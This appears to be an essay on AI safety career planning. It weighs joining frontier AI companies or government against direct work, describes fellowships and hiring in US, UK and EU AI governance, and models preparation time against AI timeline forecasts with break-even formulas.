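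Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) about two weeks after leaving, when he was about to join METR. He was pessimistic about getting governments to restrain AI while only the companies could see what their newest systems were doing, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible. He wrote that many of his former colleagues felt trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. Benton's move is a clear recent example of someone taking frontier experience to an outside safety organisation, but he was already doing safety research at Anthropic.

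#### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies in his open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to release.

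As part of his case, Bengio said that for years he had played down warnings from colleagues because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. His experience supports the worry that jobs change people's judgement, and suggests that company pay isn't the only cause, since he had made his career at a university. He also quoted Coxon on the "almost resignation" of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and were trying to make their own part of it safe.

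He granted that there are real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. He also has a stake in whether staff leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers that organisations like his needed people like them. Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. His stake doesn't make him wrong, and the letter at least offers staff somewhere to go.

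The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a broader version of this position, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander supports a global pause but doubts one will happen. He thinks that without one, the world will be safer if the most careful companies are ahead and employ people who understand the risks. In his view, telling those people to quit, whatever their role, would leave AI development to everyone else.

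Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a pause would probably fail. But he thinks that quitting publicly obviously raises the alarm, and that reasonable versions of the strategy would probably help even without a pause. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that Alexander's plan is effectively the same as a crudely nationalist one, because in both, people decide that they are the good guys and must therefore build dangerous AI first.

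This argument is mainly about people who already have influence, so it only partly settles what a newcomer should do. Coxon, Benton and Leung all had something to offer after leaving AI companies because of their experience there. 80,000 Hours tells frontier staff that their expertise and influence are rare and may soon disappear, which is a reason for them to use both now but a weaker reason for a graduate to spend years acquiring them. A graduate who joins a capabilities team to prepare for safety work contributes to the AI race from the first week, and can't be sure of leaving with Coxon's knowledge or his willingness to give up the shares.

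### Which jobs the objections apply to

The case against speeding up AI hardly applies to most general engineering jobs. An engineer who runs a bank's fraud-detection system does not bring superintelligence meaningfully closer, and can learn most of the skills that production work requires. The objection is also weak for start-ups that apply existing models. They pay frontier companies, but one engineer adds very little to that revenue. Someone who can get either kind of job, with good colleagues, can build relevant skills without first settling the dispute over speeding up AI.

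General engineering at a frontier company is harder to judge. Making the computing cluster more reliable helps every team that trains models on it, including the capabilities teams, while protecting the models from theft may reduce risk. These jobs are also the most direct route to the production safety posts that companies fill from within, so people who want those posts may first have to contribute to the AI race.

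Capabilities jobs need the strongest justification. They are the best way to learn to train models at scale, but most safety jobs don't require that skill, and an engineer could spend years on pretraining without becoming more likely to join a safety team. These jobs make the most sense for someone who can name a safety job that needs this experience and has asked the people who hire for it whether they would consider a pretraining engineer.

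Halberstadt recommends that people who join a safety team state publicly and explicitly, in advance, what would make them resign. The advice applies at least as well to engineers on other teams. An engineer could, for example, commit to resigning if they have not applied to move to safety work by a set date. According to Coxon, Anthropic employees must stay six months before their shares vest, so a new engineer there could reconsider after five months whether to stay, while leaving costs the least.

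## Government service as preparation for AI governance

AI governance is the work of making and enforcing rules for AI, such as safety tests for new models or limits on chip exports. Governments do much of this. Some people who want to do it at a think tank or nonprofit first spend a few years in a legislature, ministry, regulator or security agency to learn how the people they hope to persuade do their jobs.

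### What people learn inside

Outsiders often underestimate how many steps separate a good idea from a rule that companies obey. Suppose the US Congress passes a law that creates an agency to test AI models and authorizes $100 million a year for it. Separate committees set the agency's actual budget each year and may give it only $10 million. To issue a binding rule, the agency usually has to publish a draft, collect public comments, answer the important ones and publish a final version, which companies can challenge in court. A think-tank analyst who has never seen this happen may send an excellent proposal to people who can't act on it.

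Organisation charts can also mislead people about which government offices matter in an AI dispute. In June 2026, the Commerce Department effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the market for part of the month. According to InternetUA, it used an export-control directive, and the government's centre for testing AI models did not have a leading role in the dispute. Someone who had worked on export controls would at least have known which officials to call.

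The hiring managers and funders whom MATS Research interviewed said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought much of this knowledge was tacit and had to be learned by working in government or with a mentor who had. They also said successful policy people get on with those who disagree with them, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating processes. A staffer who has spent two years negotiating with the other party's staff has practised all three.

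Service also brings relationships and credibility. Former staffers know whom to ask about a draft bill, and officials may trust a former colleague more than a stranger to judge what is workable.

### Security clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. The main levels in the United States are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the most sensitive intelligence requires further approval.

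To get a security clearance, a person needs an employer to offer them a job that requires one and sponsor the application. The applicant then fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide whether anything the investigators found makes the person unreliable or open to pressure. With rare exceptions, only citizens qualify. The process can take months, and sometimes more than a year for Top Secret.

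People with clearances must report things such as foreign travel and close relationships with foreigners, and automated checks look for arrests and serious debts. Their access ends when they leave the job, but a new employer can usually reactivate the clearance within about two years without a full new investigation.

Agencies can revoke a clearance if the holder mishandles secrets, hides foreign ties or runs up unexplained debts, and the holder can usually appeal. People can also lose their clearances for political reasons. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the federal cybersecurity agency, and to suspend the clearances of his colleagues at the company SentinelOne.

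A security clearance is most useful to people who will work on subjects such as foreign theft of AI models, or whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring by people in the field, notes that only some public posts require one. A clearance is a useful by-product of a good job, but getting one is a poor reason to take a bad job, since it may lapse before the person needs it again.

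### How scarce the experience is

MATS Research's interviewees said the main gap among governance candidates was policy context combined with direct government experience, though few of the interviews were about governance.

Leaders of AI safety organisations were more encouraging in a 2025 survey. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reports that they struggled to find people with policy experience, but that one to three years of it seemed to be plenty. The experience they had in mind included reading a lot, building relationships, understanding legislation, contributing to public consultations and legal work, all of which someone at a nonprofit can do without working for a government. The survey is therefore decent evidence that policy experience is scarce, but weaker evidence that people have to get it in government.

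Several respondents also said that people with one to three years of experience in a relevant skill might need only a course or fellowship on AI safety to get jobs outside technical research. Someone who has worked for a Senate committee for two years might therefore be able to get a governance job after a few months of study.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found little other evidence of what governance employers want. The fullest public account dated from 2023, while newer, unpublished data pointed to a need for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The review draws on the MATS findings, so it does not independently confirm them. It also counted 15 to 20 fellowships in the field that prepare people for governance work, and guessed that a few hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these programmes had left places unfilled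 despite plenty of applications, perhaps because too few applicants were good enough.

Governments have long been short of technical people. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported some years ago that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went into government. A machine learning researcher who enters policy therefore has little competition from people with the same background.

### Short routes and what became of the people who took them

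80,000 Hours gives an example, which it acknowledges is extreme, of how quickly someone can get into policy. Elena was taking a technical degree and had little experience when she spent a summer holiday in Washington, sleeping on a friend's couch and having coffee with everyone she had met through conferences and friends of friends. One of the meetings led to an internship in the executive branch, and at 21 she was working at the White House on pandemic prevention.

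Fellowships are the most organised route into government for people with technical backgrounds. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices and committees as advisers. Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, says TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people since 2015, including 15 in January 2026, and that many arrive with no government experience. The programme used to look for science and engineering degrees, but has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists.

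The other well-known programme is the Horizon Fellowship, which pays people to work for one or two years at an executive agency, a congressional office or a think tank in Washington. It pays from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, and provides ten weeks of part-time training. It accepts people at any stage of their career and does not require policy experience, but applicants must be eligible to work in the United States.

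TechCongress and Horizon both publish encouraging figures about their alumni. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or about 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, on AI and export controls, and another works on new technologies for the Senate's homeland security committee. In an advertisement, TechCongress says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* mentions one early fellow who became a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department and another who became policy director of the Pentagon's AI centre. Horizon (2026) says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

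These figures come from organisations that are recruiting, and they don't show how much the programmes helped. Someone who gives up a technology salary to work in Congress might well have ended up in policy anyway.

In *Getting your foot in the door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) studied 2,141 people who applied to four American public-service fellowships over 19 years. They compared fellows with finalists who did not take part, using public career profiles to track their employment. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than these finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank but was still there eight years after the programme began. Fellows were no more likely to be employed overall, so the fellowships seem to have changed where people worked.

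That is the best evidence that a short placement can change a career, but some finalists may have missed out because they were weaker candidates or had lost interest in government. None of the four programmes specialised in AI, and a government job doesn't guarantee influence over AI policy. People who don't get a fellowship can still enter government, since 57% of the finalists worked there at some point afterwards.

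### The drawbacks

Getting into government is slow. Linos and colleagues cite an average federal hiring time of 98 days, more than twice as long as in the private sector. Fellowships can take longer. Horizon's latest fellowship round closed on August 30, 2026, for jobs that start by August 2027, so some successful applicants will wait almost a year.

80,000 Hours warns that working for a politician ties a person to one party. Former TechCongress fellows work for both Republicans and Democrats, but each has to choose. An AI safety background can cause similar trouble. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticised Horizon for its links to effective altruism and said its fellows had sometimes worked on policies that mattered to the movement. In April 2026, Collin Burns lasted less than a week as head of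 the government's AI testing centre. InternetUA, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which the Trump administration was then fighting. Burns is an unusually prominent case, but people who want to serve under either party have some reason to be careful about where they work first.

Junior staff also have little control over which subjects they work on. 80,000 Hours says a first government job may have nothing to do with the problem a person cares about. Even a successful technology fellow may spend only some of their time on AI. One TechCongress alumnus who works for Representative Jan Schakowsky covers emerging technologies along with labour and trade, commerce and manufacturing, consumer protection, and telecommunications.

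Officials can't always say what they think. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme that vets cloud software, wrote on LinkedIn in August 2026 that a rule favouring military veterans had made it hard to hire technologists. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that his agency temporarily put him on leave because of the post. People who have handled intelligence may need official approval before they publish anything on related subjects, even after they leave. They also can't show classified memos to a nonprofit as examples of their work. Senior federal officials generally can't lobby their former agency for a year after leaving, which makes some of their contacts less useful to a new employer during that time.

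### Washington since January 2025

The second Trump administration closed several of the best entry routes in its first year. In February 2025, the president ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four programmes that Linos and colleagues studied. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) then cut staff across the government. Fortune (2026) reports that it gutted the US Digital Corps, a programme for young technologists, and 18F, a government technology team. By December 2025, the government had lost over 300,000 employees that year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

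The same administration then started recruiting young people again. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, launched Tech Force to bring early-career engineers into agencies for two years, mostly at salaries of $130,000 to $195,000. It wanted 1,000 people by the end of March. Nextgov's *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (2026) notes that the program closely resembles the Digital Corps and reports that only 10 people had started work by late May, though OPM had hired 180 to 200. FedScoop reported about 60 people at work in June and 500 in November.

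Other routes opened in 2026. OPM started a similar scheme with NASA, as well as the Early Career Talent Network, which recruits for jobs in finance, human resources, engineering, project management and procurement. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes a military branch of Tech Force. OPM also told agencies that at least a third of their hires from outside government should be early in their careers, according to Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026).

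Getting onto a federal hiring list doesn't guarantee a job. In a memo to agencies, OPM counted 3,529 qualified candidates whom agencies could hire immediately, 1,829 of them in technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* explains that hiring from such lists is slow because agencies don't trust checks that somebody else ran. They screen the candidates again, and by then they may no longer need them. ExecutiveGov adds that agencies have had to justify every position against the administration's priorities.

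The damage to recruitment may last. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘We’re begging’*, reports that the federal workforce is the smallest in more than 60 years, and that the share of staff under 30 fell from 8.9% in September 2024 to 7.9% in January 2026. Elizabeth Linos told Rogelberg that young people were hearing contradictory messages about whether the government wanted them. In a survey reported in CBS News' *Federal workers sour on government work, decrying eroding job security*, nearly two-thirds of current and retired government workers said they would not enter public service again. Newhouse (2026), in *Some former federal employees are still struggling to find the right fit*, reports that some people who lost their jobs in 2025 still could not find work that matched their skills. Specialised federal experience may therefore be hard to transfer, though someone who knows both AI and government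 procedure is probably better placed than most.

New government technology schemes don't necessarily prepare people for AI governance. A Tech Force engineer who modernises a payments system will learn how an agency buys software and gets things approved, but may never see anyone write a regulation. Placements also end after two years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for participants to stay.

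#### The AI testing centre

The most obviously relevant employer is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, but it has had a difficult two years. It was the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and recently took its current name. Burns left in April, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November the center still had no permanent director, had a budget of $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff now reported informally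 to the White House.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it attention and money. A new employee can't count on having the same boss for a year or on publishing anything. They would still learn about testing frontier models for a government, which very few people have done. The job may therefore suit someone with other options and enough savings to leave, but it would be risky for someone who needs a public record of their work.

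### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is a more stable place to learn similar skills. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, and it still publishes research, so its staff can show future employers their work. British civil servants are also politically impartial and normally keep their jobs when the government changes, so they are less likely than congressional staff to become tied to one party. But the institute began as a research body without regulatory powers, so it is a better place to learn to test models than to enforce laws.

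Shorter options include placements of about three months for doctoral students at the UK Parliament's science office. Applicants for British security clearances usually need several years' residence in the country, which can rule out recent arrivals.

The European Union offers more experience of regulation itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A technical specialist there can learn how a regulator requests evidence from companies and decides whether it is good enough. Many of the jobs are fixed-term, and they usually go to EU citizens. The Commission also offers paid five-month traineeships, which are an easier way to find out whether the work suits someone.

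Employers surveyed by 80,000 Hours said that Europeans who understood AI safety were hard to find. They recommended the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for European AI policy, more often than anything except BlueDot's courses. A French engineer may therefore do better in Brussels than in American policy, where many government jobs are closed to foreigners.

### Serving first or joining a nonprofit

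Someone who goes straight to a governance nonprofit can work on AI from the first week, publish under their own name and avoid federal hiring freezes. They can also build many of the relationships that the surveyed employers wanted. 80,000 Hours says that think-tank posts lead to government jobs, so they could still enter government later. The main drawback is that they may advise officials for years with only a second-hand idea of what officials can do.

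MATS Research's interviewees thought working inside real policy processes was far more valuable than doing policy projects in isolation. They said people could do this at think tanks as well as in congressional offices and agencies, so the gap between working inside and outside government may be smaller than it looks. A nonprofit analyst who helps a committee draft a bill may learn more about Congress than a civil servant in an unrelated department.

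The particular job matters more than whether the employer is a government. An AI post at a committee, a regulator or Britain's AI Security Institute is probably worth taking before a junior nonprofit job, because it is direct work as well as preparation. Someone whose only government offer is in procurement at an unrelated agency would usually do better at a good nonprofit.

People who can't yet get either have a few ways to prepare without quitting their jobs. Horizon runs a part-time, online Career Accelerator from September to May and gives financial support to some participants who are between jobs. It also holds a three-day workshop in Washington. Some of last year's attendees now work at or with the White House science office and the AI testing centre. Nearly 90% of attendees said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards, but this is weak evidence because saying so requires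 no commitment.

Demand for government staff who work on AI could rise sharply if Congress regulates frontier AI. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The regulator would need people who can test models, and others who can write rules and defend them in court. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, CAISI's current budget would pay for 40 people, while a regulator with the UK AI Security Institute's budget could employ about 320.

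One of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, after someone who began a one-year fellowship in August 2027 had finished. Congress may well pass nothing, so preparing only for a job at the new regulator would be unwise. But knowledge of the Commerce Department would be useful anyway, since the department already controls exports of AI chips and has used its export powers against a frontier model.

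## How AI timelines change the calculation

Two years of preparation replace two years of direct work, wherever a person spends them. That is a small loss for someone whose work will count for another forty years and a very large one for someone whose work will count for another three. The three camps disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how many years the work will count.

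### A break-even rule

Suppose a person's work will count for another T years. If they start direct work now, they contribute one unit a year, or T units in total. If they first prepare for p years, contributing nothing in that time, and then contribute m units a year, they end up with m(T − p). Preparing wins when

m > T / (T − p)

Someone with four years left who spends two of them preparing would then have to double their yearly output to match what they would have achieved by starting immediately. With ten years left, the same two years of preparation would need to raise yearly output by only 25%. Someone with four years left who enters a five-year programme would run out of time before they could finish it and use what they learned.

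Todd did a version of this calculation in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost output in four or five years, so it would be worth doing even with a five-year horizon. That is slightly optimistic, because the person loses a year of output and then gains back a fifth of a year annually, so they break even after five years of work, or six counting the training. Todd's conclusion probably still holds for many people, since he thinks they can often gain far more than 20% by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

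### Planning without knowing the date

Nobody knows T, so it makes more sense to use a range of values. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of three useful years, a 40% chance of eight and a 30% chance of twenty. Someone who starts now would average 10.1 years of work. Someone who prepares for two years would have one, six or eighteen years left, an average of 8.1, so preparing is better only if m exceeds 10.1 ÷ 8.1, or about 1.25. Five years of preparation leaves no useful years in the three-year case and 5.7 on average, which raises the threshold to about 1.77.

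If the same person planned only for the most likely case, eight years, the thresholds would be 1.33 for two years of preparation and 2.67 for five. Planning this way makes five years of preparation look much worse because it leaves out the twenty-year case, in which the person would use the training for fifteen years.

Some people think work counts for more if AI arrives soon, since fewer people will be working on the problem and governments will be less ready. If each year of work in the three-year case counts triple, the thresholds rise to about 1.37 and 2.09. A two-year course that raised someone's output by half would still be worth taking unless work in the three-year case counted about five and a half times as much as work in the others.

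| Useful years left | Two years of preparation | Five years of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | can't pay off |
| 8 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 3, 8 or 20 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 3, 8 or 20, with the three-year case counting triple | 1.37 | 2.09 |

Under the same spread of timelines, six months of study needs to raise output by only about 5% to make up for the lost time, or 7% if the three-year case gets triple weight. Timelines therefore give little reason to skip a few months of learning something employers want, but they matter much more for a PhD.

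The rule undervalues some long programmes because it assumes that people contribute nothing while they prepare. If a doctoral student's research is half as useful as direct work, the five-year threshold falls from 1.77 to about 1.39. This is a large part of why 80,000 Hours and Lawsen could argue that the choice to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines. Being able to quit lowers the threshold much less. If a student would drop out after two years on seeing that only one useful year was left, and spend that year on direct work with no benefit from the training, the threshold falls only to about 1.72.

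The rule also overstates the case for preparing first, because some people who prepare elsewhere never move into direct work. If the chance of that is 30%, the two-year threshold rises from 1.25 to about 1.8.

### What the job would have taught

People in direct work learn too, so m is easy to overestimate. Let d be the yearly output that the person would have reached after the same p years in a direct job. Preparing then wins when

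m > d + p / (T − p)

Suppose one person spends two years preparing while another starts direct work now and produces one unit a year during that time. If ten years remain at the start, the person who prepares must then produce 0.25 units a year more than the other to match their total output. If two years of direct work have raised the other person's output to 1.5 units a year, the person who prepares must produce 1.75. If only four years remain at the start, they must produce 2.5.

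The formula still assumes that a newcomer contributes a full unit a year from the start, which Ngo doubted. Someone who would contribute nothing in their first two years of direct work loses no output by spending those years preparing elsewhere, so they should choose whichever option would teach them more. Shorter timelines don't change that comparison until too few years remain for either option to lead to a useful contribution.

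Nobody can measure m or d, and Adekoya and colleagues were right that this makes general advice difficult. People can still get a rough idea by asking someone who hires for the job they want, "What work would you trust a candidate with after two years on each route?"

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI progress have changed a lot in a short time. Short timelines became less popular in 2025, but 80,000 Hours reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems would improve AI so quickly that they would set off runaway progress.

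The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published the most aggressive of the detailed forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

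Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Several methods of extrapolation then gave them dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

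Others, forecasting before METR's estimate, expected full automation of AI research somewhat later. In an interview recorded on 7 May and summarised by Qureshi (2026), Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave it a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Forecasters whose record Todd trusted saw about a 10% chance that full automation would begin during 2026. In Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

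*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the slowest recent forecast, based on a survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records between 20 April and 11 May. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this forecast with the annual *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without saying what would count.

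These dates conflict less than they seem to, because they are forecasts of different things. A company could automate its own research years before AI can do most office jobs cheaply. But the panel's date probably deserves less weight than the others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, experts had made the same mistake to a lesser degree, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd, who sat on the panel, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less, but the score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem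 of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd also found that most forecasters had been right about the economy, since AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. People planning careers therefore can't tell from a forecast of when AI research will be automated when officials will stop needing advice or nonprofits will stop needing managers.

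The forecasts also change often. The AI Futures Project updates its estimates every quarter, so someone who starts a two-year master's degree now will see about eight revisions before they finish. It seems unwise to choose a career that makes sense only if the current estimate is right.

### When a person's own impact peaks

Todd thinks people planning a career should ask when they will be able to do the most good, which may not be when AGI arrives. The best opportunities could come just before and just after it. If the change is slow, there might still be a lot to do 10 or 15 years later. He told The Cognitive Revolution that everyone should plan for at least the next five to ten years.

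He uses three scenarios. In the fast one, the frontier companies automate AI research within a few years, as people there expect. Each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers and make something like five years of progress in one year. AGI would follow by about 2030, or even in 2028, when most people would still have their jobs and there would be few capable robots.

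In the medium scenario, the companies have underestimated the obstacles. Their supply of computing power grows more slowly once they have to wait for new chip factories, so AI research isn't automated until the early 2030s. Todd thinks an intelligence explosion could still happen without a rapid software feedback loop, but building enough chips would stretch it over 3 to 10 years. Very powerful systems would arrive by the end of the 2030s.

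In the slow scenario, current methods stop working well, further scaling becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, potentially for decades. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that this seemed increasingly unlikely, though he thought a shortage of computing power could cause it. He said this six months before the METR estimate, which makes the slow scenario look even less likely.

In the fast scenario, someone with a senior official's career capital can do a lot, but most students can do little. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd gave the example of someone who has just started university and may not have graduated when AGI arrives in 2029. He thought a person who had spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or 100 times better able to help than a new graduate.

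But work on AI risk becomes less neglected each year and the chance of being too late rises, so a person's leverage falls. Todd said the best year for someone's impact is when their rising ability crosses their falling leverage. More precisely, it is the year when ability multiplied by leverage is greatest. Suppose leverage falls by 20% a year. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if the person's ability rises by more than 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

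If ten years in government made a graduate ten times more able to help, their ability would grow by an average of 26% a year, and they would gain almost nothing by waiting. If it made them a hundred times more able, growth would average 58% a year and waiting would clearly be better. Todd's range of 10 to 100 is therefore consistent with either choice. People also tend to learn fastest at the beginning, so the best time to stop preparing would probably come well before the ten years were up.

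### Work worth doing early and work worth leaving until later

The break-even rule treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever somebody does it. The philosopher Toby Ord disputed this in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, which is about reducing dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought the timing of the work could change its value tenfold in either direction.

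Ord's reason for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that people can't see distant dangers clearly. Somebody who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that another problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

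Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it helps to find out soon. Training is also worth more early, because people have longer to use it. An early hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of work later. Starting early also helps with work that people have to do in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, but Ord didn't know how many years in advance it has to begin.

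At the time, a survey had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 among experts overall and 2050 among leading AI researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he suggested that the best career advice might shift over the coming decades from building the movement to accumulating flexible resources and then to specialist technical work, which supported the case for preparing first.

The same reasoning now gives less support to long preparation. Researchers can test today's models for deception and hidden goals, so they are much less likely to study the wrong kind of system than they were in 2014. There is also less time for a movement to grow or for people to use their training. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, almost all the time that Ord set aside for preparation has passed.

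Early specialists may not have wasted their effort. Todd published a short call for people to work on AI in 2016, when he and others could see that deep learning was working but did not foresee language models. He says that people who followed it are now often in senior positions, and that he almost wishes he had done the same. This could be survivorship bias, since people who joined in 2016 and left are harder to notice. But it suggests that early technical work taught people the field and gave them a place in it, even if their first projects went out of date. Ord also noted that early research might give the subject academic credibility and attract more people.

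### Choosing a date to plan by

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to act as if he had four years before AI development had gone far enough that he should substantially change what he was doing, and another three before AI had transformed the world beyond recognition. He called these periods the "midgame" and the "endgame". His median estimate for the midgame was longer than four years.

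He compared his position to that of a first-year student on a four-year degree, who has time to learn but shouldn't waste it, since each month is about 2% of the course. He planned to spend about 70% of his effort on his current research and 20% on learning things without immediate benefits, such as how generative models work. He also wanted to do a little to prepare for the endgame, for example by talking to people at the AI companies about how he might work with them.

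His four years end in 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, his deliberately early date will be about right. If the estimate in the Redwood post is closer to the truth, he may have some extra years. By one of his own tests, though, the endgame may have started early. He defined it as the period when AI companies believe they are building models that will imminently be transformative, and several of them now say they are.

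Planning on four years made sense for Shlegeris whichever forecast is right, because he was already doing safety research and would have lost little if AI had taken much longer. A newcomer who used his dates today would be in a different position. If the endgame finishes in 2030, someone who starts in 2027 has three years left. Two years of preparation would leave one year for work, so it would have to triple their output just to match starting immediately.

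In the summer of 2026, an essay on AI policy careers went further and dropped the assumption of steady yearly output. Its author argued that impact in an ordinary career builds up fairly evenly over thirty years or more, so the benefits of early credentials come slowly. As superintelligence approaches, most of a person's impact may come from a few short periods when governments suddenly have to act, as they did when Covid spread in March 2020. Some people who mattered then had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly. The author gave about a 10% chance that AI could automate AI research within a year, thought it likely within about four, and called a six-year PhD "insane" on those assumptions.

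If such moments are equally likely in any year, they don't change the break-even calculation on average. A person who prepares for two years out of ten will miss a fifth of them. But preparing close to the work is much better than preparing far from it, because people can drop what they are doing when a moment comes. An aide who is learning how Congress works can help write an emergency AI bill next month, but someone on a consulting project abroad can't.

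The essay is also somewhat encouraging for people early in their careers. Its author had seen many people go from knowing little about AI policy to being top experts on a narrow topic in about 12 months. The author acknowledged that these people were smart and worked very hard, but some topics are so new that one person can read nearly everything about them. If one year can make someone much more effective, it can make sense for a newcomer to prepare first even on short timelines, as long as they choose a narrow enough subject.

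### A student and a senior official

In another 2026 essay, a first-year undergraduate wondered how to plan a career when the world of 2031 might be unrecognisable, and compared rushing into technical research with staying at university to build foundations. The student gave short and medium timelines equal odds, and assumed that rushing would achieve 5 units of good if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, while studying would achieve 0 if they were short and 50 if they were medium. On average, studying would achieve 25 units and rushing 3.5. Rushing would do more good on average only if the chance of short timelines were above about 91%.

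The student admitted that the numbers were made up, and the result depends heavily on one of them. If studying would achieve 10 units instead of 50, rushing would be the better choice once the chance of short timelines passed about 62%. The figure of 50 may suit a student who could only do independent research without a mentor and would run out of money before learning much. It is less plausible for a student with an offer from a good safety team, who would keep learning on the job and might also achieve a lot by the 2030s.

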